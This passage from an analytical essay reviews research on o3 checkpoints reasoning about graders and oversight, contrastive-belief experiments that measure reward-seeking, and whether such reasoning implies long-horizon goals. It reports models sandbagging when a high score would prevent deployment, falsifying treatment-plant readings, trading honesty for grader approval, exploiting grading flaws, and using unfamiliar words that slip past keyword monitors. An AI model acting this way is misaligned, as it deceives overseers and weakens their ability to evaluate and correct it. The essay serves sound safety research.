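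A model that writes more might mention everything more often, so the researchers also checked the length of its reasoning. In one test, the model records readings at a treatment plant and has an incentive to falsify them. The share of samples with metagaming rose steadily in this test while the total amount of reasoning stayed roughly constant, so longer reasoning can't explain the increase. But a sample counts the same whether it contains one sentence about a grader or fifty, so the share doesn't measure how much of the model's thinking went to the subject.

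The most interesting result for premise 9 comes from a question-answering test in which the model learns that its score will affect whether its developers deploy it. In the standard version, a score above a threshold prevents deployment, while in the reversed version a score below the threshold does. The model's awareness of the evaluation rose significantly during training only in the standard version.

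A system that allocated its thinking by value would behave this way. In the reversed version, accurate answers lead to both a good score and deployment, so working out what the evaluators want is unlikely to change the model's choice. In the standard version, a good score and deployment conflict, so working out what the evaluators want might change the choice, as premise 3 requires. But a test that penalizes good answers is also strange, and the model may have commented on it for that reason. One pair of scenarios can't separate these explanations.

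The researchers also saw almost no reasoning about feedback or oversight in very simple coding tasks, in single questions about AI research, or in a set of about 100 scenarios where the user explicitly permits an otherwise worrying action. The exception among these scenarios was a request for a realistic phishing email for a training course. The request left room for doubt about what the model should do, and the model reasoned at length about how someone might grade its reply.

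Later training did not affect all the tests alike. The table compares the last checkpoint before safety training with the released version of o3.

| Test | Metagaming before safety training | Metagaming in released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding task that is impossible to complete | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Questions where a high score prevents deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% |
| Plant readings with an incentive to falsify | 54.9% | 2.7% |

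Such reasoning seems to be rare in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of conversations in a sample of recent traffic from OpenAI staff using its coding agent, Codex, and in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of public ChatGPT traffic. The two rates are not comparable, because they come from different models and one counts conversations while the other counts turns. Reviewers checked only cases that an automatic monitor had flagged, so both rates leave out any cases the monitor missed.

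These rates are far lower than those in the table, where the smallest figure is 2.7%. The alignment tests give the model many reasons to think about oversight. One, for instance, asks it to send its survey answers to a safety review board. Most people's questions to ChatGPT contain nothing like this. Both sets of figures could come from a system that thinks about its overseers whenever the answer matters, or from one that thinks about them whenever a prompt brings them to mind.

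Similar reasoning appears in work unrelated to the o3 run. *SCARCE* (2026), a study of multi-agent coding systems, quotes agents that had no time left before a deadline and had to say how much they needed. They suspected they were being tested, considered what a grader would expect, and concluded that they should be honest and admit the time had run out. The quotations don't show how often this happened.

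### Whether beliefs about graders change behaviour

A model's written reasoning about its grader may have no effect on what it does. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested whether changing what a model believes about its grader changes its behavior.

They made two copies of a model and trained each on a set of invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One set implied that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a repeated operation in the Python language, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other set implied the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies the same programming tasks and calculated

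grader gap = (share of comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (share of comprehensions when the grader prefers loops)

If the first copy used comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, for example, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. It is important that the documents set the grader against another party, because if they mentioned only the grader, a model might write more comprehensions because it assumed that users wanted them too, or just because it had been reading about them.

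For the o3 checkpoints, the gap tended to grow from early to late capability training. The researchers also set other authorities against each other, including users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European regulation. Those gaps stayed small and changed much less, so the model hadn't simply become more obedient to everyone.

Beliefs about the grader also affected honesty. In one test, a model has to promise its supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then can't complete the task without it. Højmark and colleagues taught one copy of each checkpoint that the grader rewards completing tasks at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and taught the other copy the opposite. The two copies of the early checkpoint behaved similarly, but the late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on which it had been taught. The test with falsified plant readings gave a similar result.

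The researchers tested the method on models whose tendencies they already knew. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to exploit flaws in its grading. That version had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. The gap changed much less in a second model, which had learned such exploits less thoroughly. The researchers also trained three models, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, they used the method to correctly identify whom each model had been trained to please.

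A model's grader gap suggests why thinking about graders could be valuable to it. A model with a gap of zero makes the same choice whatever it believes the grader wants, so it would gain nothing by finding out. A model with a large gap chooses differently depending on what it believes the grader wants. But the experiment supplied that information through training and did not measure whether the model would have put any thought into finding it. Højmark and colleagues stress that a model can think about oversight and then ignore what the grader wants, or follow a grader's known preferences without thinking about them.

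The study doesn't independently confirm the metagaming results, since it used checkpoints from the same kind of o3 run and both Schoen and Nitishinskaya worked on it. But it makes the late checkpoint's reasoning about graders harder to dismiss as meaningless.

### A grade is not a long-horizon goal

Even if a model chose all its thoughts for their effect on its next grade, premise 9 would still need support, because the argument is about long-horizon goals. A grade usually arrives as soon as the task ends, so getting a good one is a short-horizon goal.

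*Demand characteristics a threat model for reward seeking* explains the o3 checkpoint's behaviour without assuming that the model has a distant goal or a plan to protect one. In psychology, demand characteristics are cues from which participants in an experiment can infer what the experimenter expects. Language models are trained on text about graders and alignment tests before reinforcement learning begins, so they can guess what a task is meant to measure. When a guess happens to help them score well, reinforcement learning strengthens the habit. This explanation fits most of the evidence about the checkpoint.

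A long-term plan could produce the same behaviour, though. A model whose goal was to have influence next year might seek high grades now as a step towards it. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, which discusses the same late checkpoint, concludes that researchers can't yet tell whether such a model pursues reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. Questioning the model doesn't settle this, because almost any question leads it to reason at length about what the questioner hopes to hear.

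The author doubts that this model was pursuing a hidden long-term goal, because it wasn't capable enough at long tasks. But he warns that its obvious interest in reward doesn't prove it had no further aim. If seeking reward always served a distant goal well, a model could come to seek reward out of habit and rarely think about the goal. Another commentator replied that a careful schemer would not have pursued reward so openly. Counting how often the model mentions a grader can't settle this disagreement without a better way to identify a model's goal.

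The released version of o3 provides slightly better evidence of concern about later events. In the test where a high score prevents deployment, it deliberately did badly or otherwise misbehaved in 10.8% of samples, compared with 1.7% for the checkpoint before safety training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya think the consequences for deployment, or for the model's abilities, were at least part of the reason. The behaviour persisted when researchers varied the test in many ways. Deployment comes after the task, so this goes beyond an interest in the immediate score. However, the model learned of the consequence from the test, whereas Premise 9 requires a system to consider such questions because the answers are valuable, even when nobody has raised them.

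Researchers could test this more directly by giving a model a project lasting months and varying only how useful it would be to know whether its overseers will let it finish. In one version the model could choose between oak and pine, as the plantation program does, and in another it could plant only pine. If premise 9 is true, the model should think more about shutdown in the first version than in the second. It should also think less about shutdown when a question about tree disease would affect the harvest more.

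The method of contrasting beliefs could help with such a test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the full paper on the grader experiments, suggests using it to study other tendencies that are hard to measure because models suspect they are being tested. Researchers might teach two copies of a model different facts about how often overseers end long projects, then compare the plans the copies choose. They would have to measure the copies' thinking separately.

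### What written reasoning leaves out

Most of these studies rely on what models write before answering, and it is not always clear what should count as metagaming. The definition depends on a boundary between a scenario and everything outside it, but a model sees only the text of the prompt. Someone who sets a programming task may or may not expect the model to consider how they will judge the result. In one example that Schoen and Nitishinskaya discuss, the model has to judge whether a piece of text is part of a process developers use to oversee it, which it can hardly do without thinking about oversight.

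This criticism would weaken a claim that metagaming is improper, but the researchers don't make that claim and say that metagaming does no harm in itself. The criticism also makes the exact percentages less meaningful, since another reader might draw the boundary elsewhere. It matters less for comparisons between checkpoints given the same prompts, because differences in the prompts can't be the reason later checkpoints reason about oversight more. The boundary doesn't matter for premise 9, since a thought about a grader is equally useful to the model whether or not the prompt's writer expected it.

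A reader can also miss the reasoning altogether if it uses unfamiliar words. As training went on, the o3 checkpoints increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whoever or whatever might be judging them. They also used "Redwood", apparently after Redwood Research, for many things connected with testing or safety. In the five tests the researchers studied most closely, the checkpoints wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI". Finding these terms took extensive reading by hand. A monitor that looked only for familiar words would have underestimated how much of this reasoning there was, and the error would have grown during training.

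Even reasoning that is easy to recognise may not explain the model's choice. The o3 checkpoints often considered many conflicting interpretations of a task before acting, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not tell directly from the text why a model took a misaligned action. In the survey test, reasoning about oversight increased greatly during training, but the rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it began. If the extra reasoning had no effect on what the model did, it had no value in the sense premise 9 requires.

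Models may also think about graders without writing those thoughts down. In the test with falsified plant readings, metagaming almost disappeared in the released model, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for the intended reasons, or it may still consider how it will be judged but no longer write about it. The researchers say they can't yet tell which happened, and that training a model not to write such thoughts could make them harder to detect.

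One alternative is to monitor a model's internal activity. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.8 and detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of the training episodes it sampled.
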